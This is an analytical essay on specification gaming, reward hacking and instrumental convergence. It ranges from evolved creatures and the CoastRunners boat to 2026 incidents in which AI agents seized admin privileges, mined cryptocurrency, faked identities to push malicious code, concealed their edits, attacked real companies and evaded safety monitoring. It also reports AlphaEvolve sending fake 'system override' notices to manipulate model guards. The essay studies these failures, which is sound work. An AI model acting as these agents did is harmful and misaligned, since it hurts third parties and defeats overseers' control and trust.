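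Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that designers can predict something useful about an agent even when they cannot foresee its strategy. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he can predict that they will arrive.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* develops the idea for agents that are better than we are at some task. The name comes from Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who found that he could not write a convincing story about a superhuman mind. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Its programmers were weaker players, so they could not have predicted its exact moves. They still knew that it would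 try to win, and could expect it to beat most people.

The entry uses an imaginary program called RandomBlue to show that this describes more than ignorance. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. RandomBlue then picks a move at random using your probabilities, so if you gave a certain knight move a 5% chance, RandomBlue plays it 5% of the time.

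At every turn, your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should worry, because it has probably found something you missed. You should feel better about the game if RandomBlue makes such a move, because it has probably picked a bad one at random.

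A commenter on *expected creative surprises*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, pointed out that we can also be confident that an opponent who moves completely at random will lose. Unpredictable moves are therefore not themselves evidence of skill. We need some other reason to think that the agent is good at the task, such as its record or knowledge of how it chooses.

People can predict an agent's moves in a task like tic-tac-toe, which is simple and closed enough that they already know the best play and the agent cannot improve on it. In more open tasks, an agent's intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, are sometimes easier to predict than its final goal.

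A system's score may not match what its designer wants. In chess the two match, because the programmers wanted the program to win and scored it on winning. With the cleaning robot, the designer can be confident only that a well-trained robot will produce a low sensor reading. Whether the room will be clean depends on how the robot lowers the reading, which the designer can't predict.

### The highest-scoring option may be one nobody considered

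Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes how a designer can reason carefully about a goal and still go wrong. Suppose an AI maximises a score *U*, while the designer actually values *V*. The designer considers some policies and finds that the one with the highest expected *U*, π₁, also does well on *V*. The designer concludes that an AI that maximises *U* will adopt π₁, and that this will be good.

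The mistake is that the AI searches a larger set of policies. That set includes π₁, but it may also include a policy π₀ that the designer never considered, with

$$E[U \mid \pi_0] > E[U \mid \pi_1] \quad\text{and}\quad E[V \mid \pi_0] < E[V \mid \pi_1]$$

The designer may have been right about every policy they compared.

The entry's main example is a 2009 talk by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed that the best goal for an AI would be to keep improving how far it can compress its sensory data. Compressing data means finding a shorter description of it, much as scientists do when they replace a table of observations with a law. Schmidhuber therefore expected an AI with this goal to do science and make art.

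Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, suggested a different outcome. The AI could build a device that encrypts a very regular stream of ones and zeros, so that the stream looks like noise and can't be compressed, and then reveals the key. The AI could suddenly describe the whole stream in a few words, which would count as an enormous gain in compression, and the device could start again with a new key. This strategy would score higher than science on *U* but almost nothing on *V*.

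Nobody built either machine, so the exchange is evidence about how people reason about goals, not about what an AI would do. An expert in the field missed an option that a listener found within minutes. But a given AI might not find a better-scoring option even if one exists. The calculation about rare strategies applies here too, so a weak search may never find the encryption device and may stay with science.

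Arbital's remedies change how the AI searches as well as how it is scored. Designers could approve a limited set of policies and confine the AI to it, instead of letting it search as widely as possible and banning the bad results. They could also build AIs that stop at a good enough score. Both remedies give up some of the inventions that make search attractive.

### Do more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more?

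A strong search can do worse than a weak one when the reward is partly right. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models this by splitting the reward for an answer into two parts:

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

The reward here is α*q* + (1 − α)*s*, where *q* is how acceptable the answer really is, *s* is some irrelevant feature that people's ratings happened to reward, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on real quality. Suppose α is 0.6 and *s* is polish. A sound but plain answer with *q* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.2 earns 0.62. A polished bluff with *q* = 0.4 and *s* = 1 earns 0.64, so it wins even though most of the weight is on quality. The reward will look fine on a model that never produces such bluffs, but training will teach a model that can produce them to do so. The paper gives a simple case of its own in which training lowers the rate of acceptable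 answers, although the reward had appeared to predict acceptability.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan and colleagues tested the effect of capability on agents trained with flawed rewards. They built nine such rewards in four simulated environments, including road traffic and blood sugar control. Some rewards included the right considerations but weighted them wrongly, such as by putting too little weight on acceleration, which increases carbon emissions. Others used the wrong measure for a concept, such as cars' average speed instead of their commuting time. The rest measured the right thing over too small an area or too short a period. Pan and colleagues trained each agent on the flawed reward and then evaluated it on the true one. They also varied how capable the agents were, for example by changing the size of the neural network or the length of training.

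The more capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a busy highway, and its reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with smaller networks merged, but those with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This kept the many cars on the highway from slowing down, which raised the average speed, but the stopped car's journey went on indefinitely. The change came suddenly as the networks grew, so a developer who had tested only the smaller ones would have had little warning. Pan and colleagues call such sudden changes phase transitions.

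These were small, older networks that learned one task from scratch. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that the pattern carries over to large language models. They write that high-scoring answers tend to be good early in training, but that further training pushes the model toward unusual answers the grader was not built to judge, which makes the score unreliable. They also think that exploiting the grader often takes less computation than doing the task. Their explanation is plausible and fits Pan and colleagues' results, but they present it as a hypothesis that organises other people's findings.

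Recent agents still exploit their graders. *automated alignment researchers* (2026) describes AI agents that each develop methods for fixing a failure of AI alignment, such as one in a model's behaviour, and submit them to be scored on a set of benchmarks. Monitoring of 1,601 runs found cheating in 2.4% of them, or about 38. Some agents built training data that imitated the benchmark, and some hid a step that broke the rules. Others resubmitted an unchanged method to get a better score through random variation. Resubmitting in this way is a small search. If a method has a one in twenty chance of a lucky score each time, fourteen submissions give it a better than even chance of getting at least one.

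A rate of 2.4% in one set of runs cannot show whether cheating rises with capability. Testing that would require giving weaker and stronger models the same flawed grader, as Pan and colleagues did with their networks. In ordinary use, cheating could rise or fall as models become more capable. Stronger models can find more exploits, but they are also better at working out what people meant, and developers keep repairing graders and training models not to cheat.

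## Inventions and loopholes from the same search

The same kind of search produces both exploits of a flawed score and solutions that people admire. An invention is an unforeseen strategy that satisfies both the specification and the designer's intent. A loophole satisfies the specification but defeats the intent. A disputed shortcut satisfies the specification, but people disagree about whether it serves the intent, often because nobody spelled it out.

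Whether a strategy is called an invention or a loophole depends on how it relates to what somebody wanted, not on how the search found it. If loopholes came from a different process, a developer could hope to build a search that produces only inventions. Most of the evidence suggests that the same process produces both.

### Falling creatures, an empty list and a robot on its elbows

Much of the older evidence comes from digital evolution, the kind of search that produced the litter robot in Ronald and Sipper's example. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers in the field for first-hand accounts of surprises, and in 2020 they published 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. They chose the most striking ones, so the collection doesn't show how often such surprises happen. But it describes how the researchers calculated most of the scores,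 so the cases are easy to compare.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He hoped they would develop limbs or snakelike movements, and scored each one on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Instead, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over. Falling turned their height into speed, and some added a somersault to travel further.

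Another search, GenProg, repairs faulty programs by evolving their code. Its fitness function is the number of tests the repaired program passes. Researchers gave it a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers, along with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

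Antoine Cully's team wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after some of its legs or motors broke, so they used simulated evolution to build a large collection of gaits in advance. They described each gait by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground, and searched for the fastest gait for every combination of fractions. The team thought it would be impossible to walk with all six fractions at zero, but the search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air.

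Lehman and colleagues put the falling creatures and the empty list under badly specified fitness functions, and the elbow-walking robot under results that exceeded expectations. Yet the robot and the falling creatures both depended on how the simulation started. The robot started on its feet, and it met the zero-contact condition only because the researchers ignored the first few tenths of a second of each simulation. The creatures scored well because they started with height to lose. Cully's team could welcome elbow-walking because a robot with broken legs might need it, but Sims had no use for creatures that fell over.

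The results after Sims repaired the test are better evidence that the search itself was not at fault. Sims gave each creature time to settle before measuring its speed, and fixed errors in the simulated physics that other creatures had exploited to swim or jump. With these changes to the test conditions, the creatures evolved many other ways of moving, which was the sort of result Sims had wanted.

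Such repairs do not always work the first time. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump, and at first scored them on the highest point their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into motionless towers. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, and evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole. It improved the jumping score almost tenfold by toppling over and swinging its foot into the air, without jumping.

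People can also mistake an invention for a loophole. Babak Hodjat tested an evolutionary system on a multiplexer problem, in which a program must learn to forward the right input signal. Some of the evolved solutions seemed to have too few rules to work, so the experimenters suspected a scoring error. They checked one of these solutions on every possible input, and it was right every time. It used the order in which the system evaluated rules to leave out some of the logic. That order, too, was an undocumented quirk of the test system, but the solution was still the correct multiplexer the experimenters wanted.

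Lehman and colleagues point out that loopholes are often simpler than intended solutions. Falling takes less machinery than walking, for example, and returning nothing takes less code than sorting. A search that works by small changes may therefore reach a loophole first. That would make loopholes more common, but the same process would still find both loopholes and intended solutions.

### A Go move and a boat race

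Two results from 2016 are outdated as demonstrations of what AI can do, but they are still the standard examples of an invention and a loophole.

AlphaGo played Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory. DeepMind, which built it, first trained it on thousands of games between human experts and then had it play thousands more against versions of itself. One neural network, the policy network, proposed moves, and another, the value network, predicted the winner. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move astonished expert observers. DeepMind puts the chance of anyone using that move at 1 in 10,000. According to Envisioning's *Move 37*, this figure was the policy network's estimate of the chance that a human player would choose it.

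AlphaGo played the move because its choice depended only partly on its estimate of what a human would do. The blogger katbailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasons that the search must have given the move a very high value to overcome such a low starting probability. That value came partly from the value network and partly from fast simulated games played to the end. Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine until he saw the move, which he considered creative. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), still calls it creative in *From games to biology and beyond*.

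The other example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) explains that the researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle repeatedly and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

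AlphaGo and the boat both learned by trial and error to raise a number, and both found strategies that people playing the same game did not usually use. AlphaGo's number recorded whether it had won, which was what DeepMind wanted, while the boat's number counted the targets it hit. For human racers the targets are a bonus on the way to the finish, so the game's makers had little reason to worry about a player who stayed in the lagoon to keep hitting them.

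Both verdicts would reverse if the developers had wanted something different. If OpenAI had wanted the highest possible score, as some human players of arcade games do, the lagoon strategy would have been a discovery. Only one expert in 10,000 would play move 37, so it would have been a mistake in a program meant to imitate human experts, which was the aim of the first stage of AlphaGo's training.

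### New mathematics and false records

A stricter comparison would keep the search the same and vary only the problem. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues come close to this in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), using AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves computer programs. A language model rewrites some of the better programs found so far, an evaluator runs the new versions and gives each a numerical score, and the system keeps the best to rewrite again. In most of these experiments, each program was itself a search method that had a fixed time to find a better mathematical object than the current best.

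The team tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36, and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

One of the improvements was in the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions, the answer is six. In eleven dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. Its evaluator added up the overlaps between spheres, so a perfect arrangement would score exactly zero. Because computers round numbers, the program could only get extremely close to zero, and the tiny remaining overlap might have meant that 593 spheres didn't actually fit. Georgiev and colleagues therefore used a mathematical argument to show that an exact arrangement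 exists near the approximate one.

Another improvement concerns how evenly the sum of two random numbers can be spread. Suppose you choose a probability distribution over an interval of length one half and add two numbers drawn independently from it. The sum falls in an interval of length one, and the aim is to make the peak of its distribution as low as possible. A perfectly even spread would have a peak of 1, but mathematicians had proved that nobody can get below 1.28, and the best anyone had managed was 1.50992. AlphaEvolve got it down to 1.5032. The distribution it found looks very irregular, which may be why other optimisation methods could not improve on it.

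A related problem asks for a function that keeps a large overlap with itself when shifted by any distance up to 1. Earlier work had proved that the relevant measure of overlap cannot exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve also produced a highly irregular function for this problem, but its score was impossibly high because the evaluator estimated areas numerically and errors in that estimate inflated the result. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always eventually found a way to cheat on this problem.

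AlphaEvolve found strange, jagged functions for two closely related problems. One was a mathematical record and the other was worthless, but nobody could have told which was which from their shape. The important difference was what the team allowed as an answer. For the successful problem, they accepted only step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of equal intervals. A computer can calculate the peak for a step function exactly, so there is no estimate to exploit. For the other problem, which was the first they attempted, they let AlphaEvolve propose any function. They write that they would use step functions if they tried it again.

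The comparison is imperfect because they also ran the two searches differently. On the early problem, AlphaEvolve proposed functions directly instead of evolving programs to look for them. But the broader report suggests the same conclusion. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system found flaws in the set-up instead of real solutions, and they recommend better evaluators to address it.

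### Specification gaming and reward hacking

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The falling creatures, the empty list, the circling boat and the impossible function all fit this definition. Move 37 and the 593 spheres do not, because in both cases the system achieved the intended outcome.

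Reward hacking is specification gaming directed at the reward or grading signal. In all the examples so far, the agent gamed a score, so they are also cases of reward hacking. Many writers use the terms interchangeably for this reason. The distinction matters when a designer gives instructions in words, because an agent can obey the wording of an instruction but defeat its purpose, without gaining any reward.

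Krakovna and colleagues also discuss reward tampering, in which an agent changes the thing that represents its objective, such as a reward function stored on a computer. In a GenProg experiment that came close to this, researchers scored programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files, after which the scoring code gave perfect marks to that program and all its competitors. The boat, by contrast, collected points without changing the game's scoring.

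Reward hacking occurs in advanced AI models as well as in small programs and video games. In June 2025 METR, which tests such models, described recent ones that tried to "cheat" on its tasks and get impossibly high scores. METR later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR detected more exploitation of its tests than it had seen in any public model tested with the same set-up. The model sometimes used trial submissions to learn about hidden tests, and in one case it obtained hidden code with information about the expected answer.

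METR estimated the model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted the flagged attempts as failures, as it normally does. When METR counted them as successes, the estimate was too high for it to consider its test reliable. Learning the answers to a hidden test is a fairly clear case of cheating, so METR's usual rule seems right here, but the same behaviour can produce very different measurements depending on what evaluators count as cheating.

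### Where designers disagree

People who know exactly what an agent did sometimes still disagree about whether it solved the problem. Two of the anecdotes Lehman and colleagues collected are about robots that got around a handicap. One is the robot that walked on its elbows, and the other is a robot arm that had to move a small box around a table. After the arm had learned to grasp the box, researchers disabled its gripper so it couldn't open and close, and expected the arm to push the box about clumsily. Instead, the search found a way to hit the box so that the box forced the gripper open and lodged inside.

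Lehman and colleagues describe the arm as undermining the experimenters' intent and list it among the exploited bugs. That is reasonable if the researchers disabled the gripper to find out what an arm can do without grasping. But if they had wanted to know how well a damaged arm could cope, as Cully's team did with the six-legged robot, the same movement would have been an excellent result.

A team at the University of Freiburg trained an agent that found a previously unknown flaw in the video game Q*bert. After the agent finished the first level in a particular way, the game failed to move on to the next and kept giving it points. The agent scored nearly a million, while the best previous score by such a program was around 24,000. A researcher who uses games to compare learning algorithms may be satisfied with that result, for the same reason that Krakovna and colleagues saw a good sign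 in the flipped block. Someone who took the score to mean that the agent was good at playing through the levels of Q*bert would be badly misled.

Sometimes designers' instructions differ from their scoring. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, about covering most of a square grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible. They asked for a method that works for grids of every size, but scored it only on grids whose side length is a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found the best possible tiling for those grids, but its results on other sizes were uneven. The competition asked about a grid of side 2025, which is 45 squared, so AlphaEvolve solved the construction part of the original problem without meeting the team's instruction to handle every size. The team presents the result as a success and suggests trying all sizes next.

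They also saw AlphaEvolve move from an honest solution to a dishonest one in one experiment. They invented a puzzle with three doors that hide prizes of $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third answers truthfully only about the prize behind a particular door. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. Choosing at random earns $70 on average. The team had small, cheap language models play the guards and scored AlphaEvolve's programs on their average winnings.

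AlphaEvolve soon found a logically perfect strategy, which should have won $110 every time. It earned only $83 because the cheap models could not reliably follow the convoluted questions. AlphaEvolve then reworded the questions more clearly, which raised the winnings to $94. Next, it began to manipulate the guards. Asking one to answer as if it were the truthful guard raised the average to $98. Eventually it sent fake system notices telling the guards to abandon their roles. A notice about a system error raised the average to $103, and a later one about a system override won the full $110.

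The perfect solution to the puzzle therefore scored worse than the manipulation. Most people would accept the clearer wording but reject the fake notices as a solution to a logic puzzle. Asking a guard to answer as the truthful guard is harder to judge. It breaks no stated rule about allowed questions, but it works only because the guard is a language model that can fail to stay in its assigned role.

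This case is also some evidence against the claim that inventions and loopholes differ only in their relation to intent. Before the manipulative questions appeared, the language model inside AlphaEvolve wrote that, instead of playing within the rules, "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". Sims's creatures had no representation of what Sims wanted, so nothing inside them could have distinguished walking from falling. A language model often has a fairly good representation of what people want, and its written reasoning may show when it is setting that aside. Developers might be able to use this difference to catch some loopholes. But this method would not work for a model that misread the rules or didn't write its reasoning down, and people would still have to decide which rules they cared about.

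A customer-service test from late 2025 caused open disagreement. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the new model's abilities and risks, described how the model handled bookings for a simulated airline. The airline's policy prohibited changes to basic economy reservations. Some simulated customers badly needed a change, such as one who had to reschedule after a death in the family. The test's designers expected the model to refuse.

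The policy let passengers change cabin class and allowed flight changes in the higher cabins, so Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the customer out of basic economy and then changed the flights. In some cases it cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a modification. The grader marked these attempts as failures, which lowered the model's score, so they were not reward hacking. Whether they were specification gaming depends on the purpose of the policy.

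Suppose the airline sells cheap inflexible tickets so that travellers who want flexibility will pay more. A customer who buys an upgrade and then changes flights has paid more for flexibility, and the airline may be pleased with the sale. But Anthropic notes that the model could also move the customer back to the cheaper cabin afterwards. That extra step could turn a helpful idea into a loophole, because the customer would end up with a basic economy ticket for a different flight, which the policy seems designed to prevent.

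Anthropic took both views. Its launch announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, praised the solution as creative but added that similar moves in other settings could count as reward hacking. The system card credits the model with close reading and helpfulness, but also describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of its instructions. Anthropic wrote a corrected version of the airline test that fixed this problem and several other errors in the tasks and grading, so the loopholes account for only part of the change in scores. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 70% on the original test, level with the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 87.8% on the corrected version, against 77.4% for Sonnet.

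When Anthropic reworded the policy to make clear that it ruled out every route to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes, so it could evidently follow the stricter policy when it was stated explicitly. This doesn't show whether the original grader was right to expect a refusal, because the airline is fictional and has no managers to ask what they meant.

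## Intermediate steps nobody asked for

Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded a bereaved airline customer to a better seat, which they had not asked for, so that it could change their flights. Researchers call this kind of aim an instrumental subgoal, meaning one that an agent adopts because it helps achieve the assigned goal.

Most instrumental subgoals are routine, and people want agents to have them. A coding agent can't repair a program without opening its files. The worry is about a few subgoals that would help with almost any task but that people prefer to keep under human control, such as gaining access to more systems, acquiring money or computing power, and staying switched on.

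### Why different goals call for the same steps

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that a robot built only to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being turned off and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It can't win games while it is off, and more computing power should help it win more of them. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", by which he meant only that they will be present unless something counteracts them.

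The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and in a later book. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some subgoals make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, and gaining resources. An agent need not value any of these for its own sake. For example, a master key would help a robot whether its job is to sweep floors, deliver mail or look for gas leaks.

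*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved a version of the claim that Omohundro and Bostrom had argued informally. Suppose an agent can go left, where someone switches it off for good, or right, where it can settle in any of three rooms. It cares only about the reward where it ends up. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four possible endings, and in 18 of them the largest reward is in one of the rooms. An agent that always chooses best therefore goes right in three quarters of cases, although nobody designed the rewards to favour staying on. With 99 rooms, it would go right in 99% of cases.

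Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average across many possible reward functions *R*:

$$\text{power}(s) \approx \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[\text{best long-run reward attainable from } s\right]$$

If each ending's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the corridor has a power of 0.75 and the off state has a power of 0.5. The theorem applies when one choice keeps open a larger set of options that includes a copy of the other's. For any initial rewards, at least as many rearrangements of them favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

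The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, and its main results concern agents that give heavy weight to distant rewards. It also counts all rearrangements of the rewards equally, whereas a designer chooses a reward deliberately and could choose one that favours being switched off.

The most common objection is that trained systems are not optimal policies. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior came before reward, so an agent that has never gone down the corridor may not learn that it leads anywhere good. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that learned policies are rarely optimal and did not claim to have proved that a superintelligent agent would seek power. In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli extended the result to many non-optimal decision procedures, provided that changing their settings can redirect them toward different outcomes. But this result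 is also about most settings, and a developer needs to know about the particular settings of their own system.

So the mathematics shows where an incentive lies. To find out whether trained agents respond to it, people have to watch what they do.

### A timestamp, a gym class and some cryptocurrency

OpenAI described a small case in an August 2026 report on its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. During training, an agent had to publish a post with a particular date and time on a locally hosted social media site. The interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored the computer it was working on, took administrator privileges that nobody had given it, and used them to change the time. The grader then gave it a positive reward.

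As far as the report shows, the agent used the privileges only for the timestamp. But the reward reinforced the whole sequence, including the search for privileges. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. This partly answers the objection to Turner and colleagues. An agent that isn't an optimal planner can still learn to take extra access if doing so earns reward in enough of its training tasks.

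A man in Australia asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, the assistant found a flaw in the booking system and booked him into classes months beyond the normal limit. He then asked it to move him up a waiting list. It discovered that the system let one user cancel another's place, and it removed a stranger from the list.

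The account is brief, so it is hard to tell whether the assistant considered the effect on the stranger or looked for a gentler method first. The request was also awkward, since moving one person up a queue usually moves somebody else down. Still, the man just wanted to go to the gym, and nobody had set the assistant a hacking exercise.

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that during the training of ROME, an agent model from Alibaba, a firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. The team suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and diverted some of its processors to mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had prompted it to do either, and its tasks required neither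 action.

The ROME team called these actions "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use under reinforcement learning. They concluded that current models "remain markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability". They also built training examples in which the agent must complete a task while avoiding a hidden security hazard.

Mining is the closest any of these agents came to acquiring resources for general use, as Omohundro predicted. But the evidence doesn't show that the mining was "instrumental", because the team did not identify anything it helped with. They described what the agent did but not its reasons, and they did not report that it spent the money or planned to. People who break into cloud servers often mine cryptocurrency on them, so the model may have learned the association from its training text. This is only a guess, but it fits the facts about as well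 as a plan to make money does. Unless the mining served the objective in some way nobody noticed, it was not an emergent strategy in the sense used here.

### The UK test of seven models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran into a more serious case in July 2026. It was comparing two simulated computer networks by having agents try to retrieve protected data from them. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the most the models could do.

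UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs with seven models. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

In the worst sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities, and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

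According to AISI, the agent did all this to complete the task. No one had told it to deceive people or told it not to. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going outside the intended scope. But some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. None of the agents tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

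### Anthropic changes its explanation

Anthropic had found similar incidents in its own records a few days earlier, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. The first disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Each model was doing an exercise to find information hidden on a fictional target. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

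In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get into its fictional target, found a real company with nearly the same name, and attacked that company instead. An unnamed research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it. Its preparations show how subgoals multiply. The model needed an account to publish the package, and an email address to open the account. The email provider required a phone number, which cost money, so the model tried several ways of getting money. When those failed, it went back a few steps and found a different email provider. An observer who saw only the attempts to get money might have concluded that money was its goal.

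In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents more on how the tests had been set up and run than on the models' alignment. The models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted that they believed this. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had added two faults in the models to the explanation. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment, added a fourth incident, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed.

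It now calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify carrying on. Recklessness means continuing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm.

Some of the evidence for biased reasoning comes from replaying the incidents. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in its original run and edited what it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

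Opus 4.7 responded to different information. It already recognised that the company was real, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The replays measured how often it went on to interact with the company's systems in any way, including just reading pages:

| What Anthropic added to the replay | Runs in which Opus 4.7 continued |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
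| A notice on the company's system that forbade access | 23% |
| A direct instruction that forbade access | 0% |

Anthropic also built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These figures are probably too high for ordinary conditions, because the program that ran the exercises was designed to draw out bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model correctly believed that at least part of the situation was fake.

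That last point makes the results hard to interpret, because a model that behaves badly only in situations it correctly identifies as fake may be harmless elsewhere. AISI's later experiments are evidence against this interpretation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI test in simulation. Mythos 5 often claimed, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

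Milder cases occurred outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites and models that worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

### A drive toward power, or persistence on a task?

Some people see these incidents as signs of a general drive toward power, while others see agents that persisted too long with a narrow task in a setting that was too permissive or badly configured. The two interpretations predict different behaviour once extra access stops being useful. An agent with a general drive toward power should collect access and resources that its task doesn't need, keep them afterwards, and resist anyone who tries to end its run. An agent that is only persistent should take what the task seems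 to require and make no effort to keep it once the task is over.

The best evidence for narrow persistence is Anthropic's fourth incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, so the exercise became impossible. It tried to abandon the task, but the command to quit did not work. It tried to quit seven more times, and between attempts it looked for other routes and broke into a third party's machine. An agent that wanted power or continued operation would be unlikely to keep trying to quit.

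Anthropic found no sign in any of its four incidents that a model was pursuing a goal beyond the exercise. Similarly, it did not believe that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had dangerous coherent goals, though it had seen that model take misaligned actions to complete tasks.

OpenAI's figures also fit this reading. The test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, which suggests that agents went out of bounds mostly when they were stuck. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and control software from its commercial products could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and a deep-seated drive would presumably be harder to suppress this way.

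Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind such incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

One reason to suspect something more general is that the behaviour is widespread. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, points out in the same article that it has appeared at several developers, all with strong commercial reasons to get rid of it. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments where it could earn reward by cheating. In simulations afterwards, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward function and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. It had carried habits from flawed tasks into quite different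 situations, but it had done so out of a strong motivation to score well, and it seems to have sought access to raise its score.

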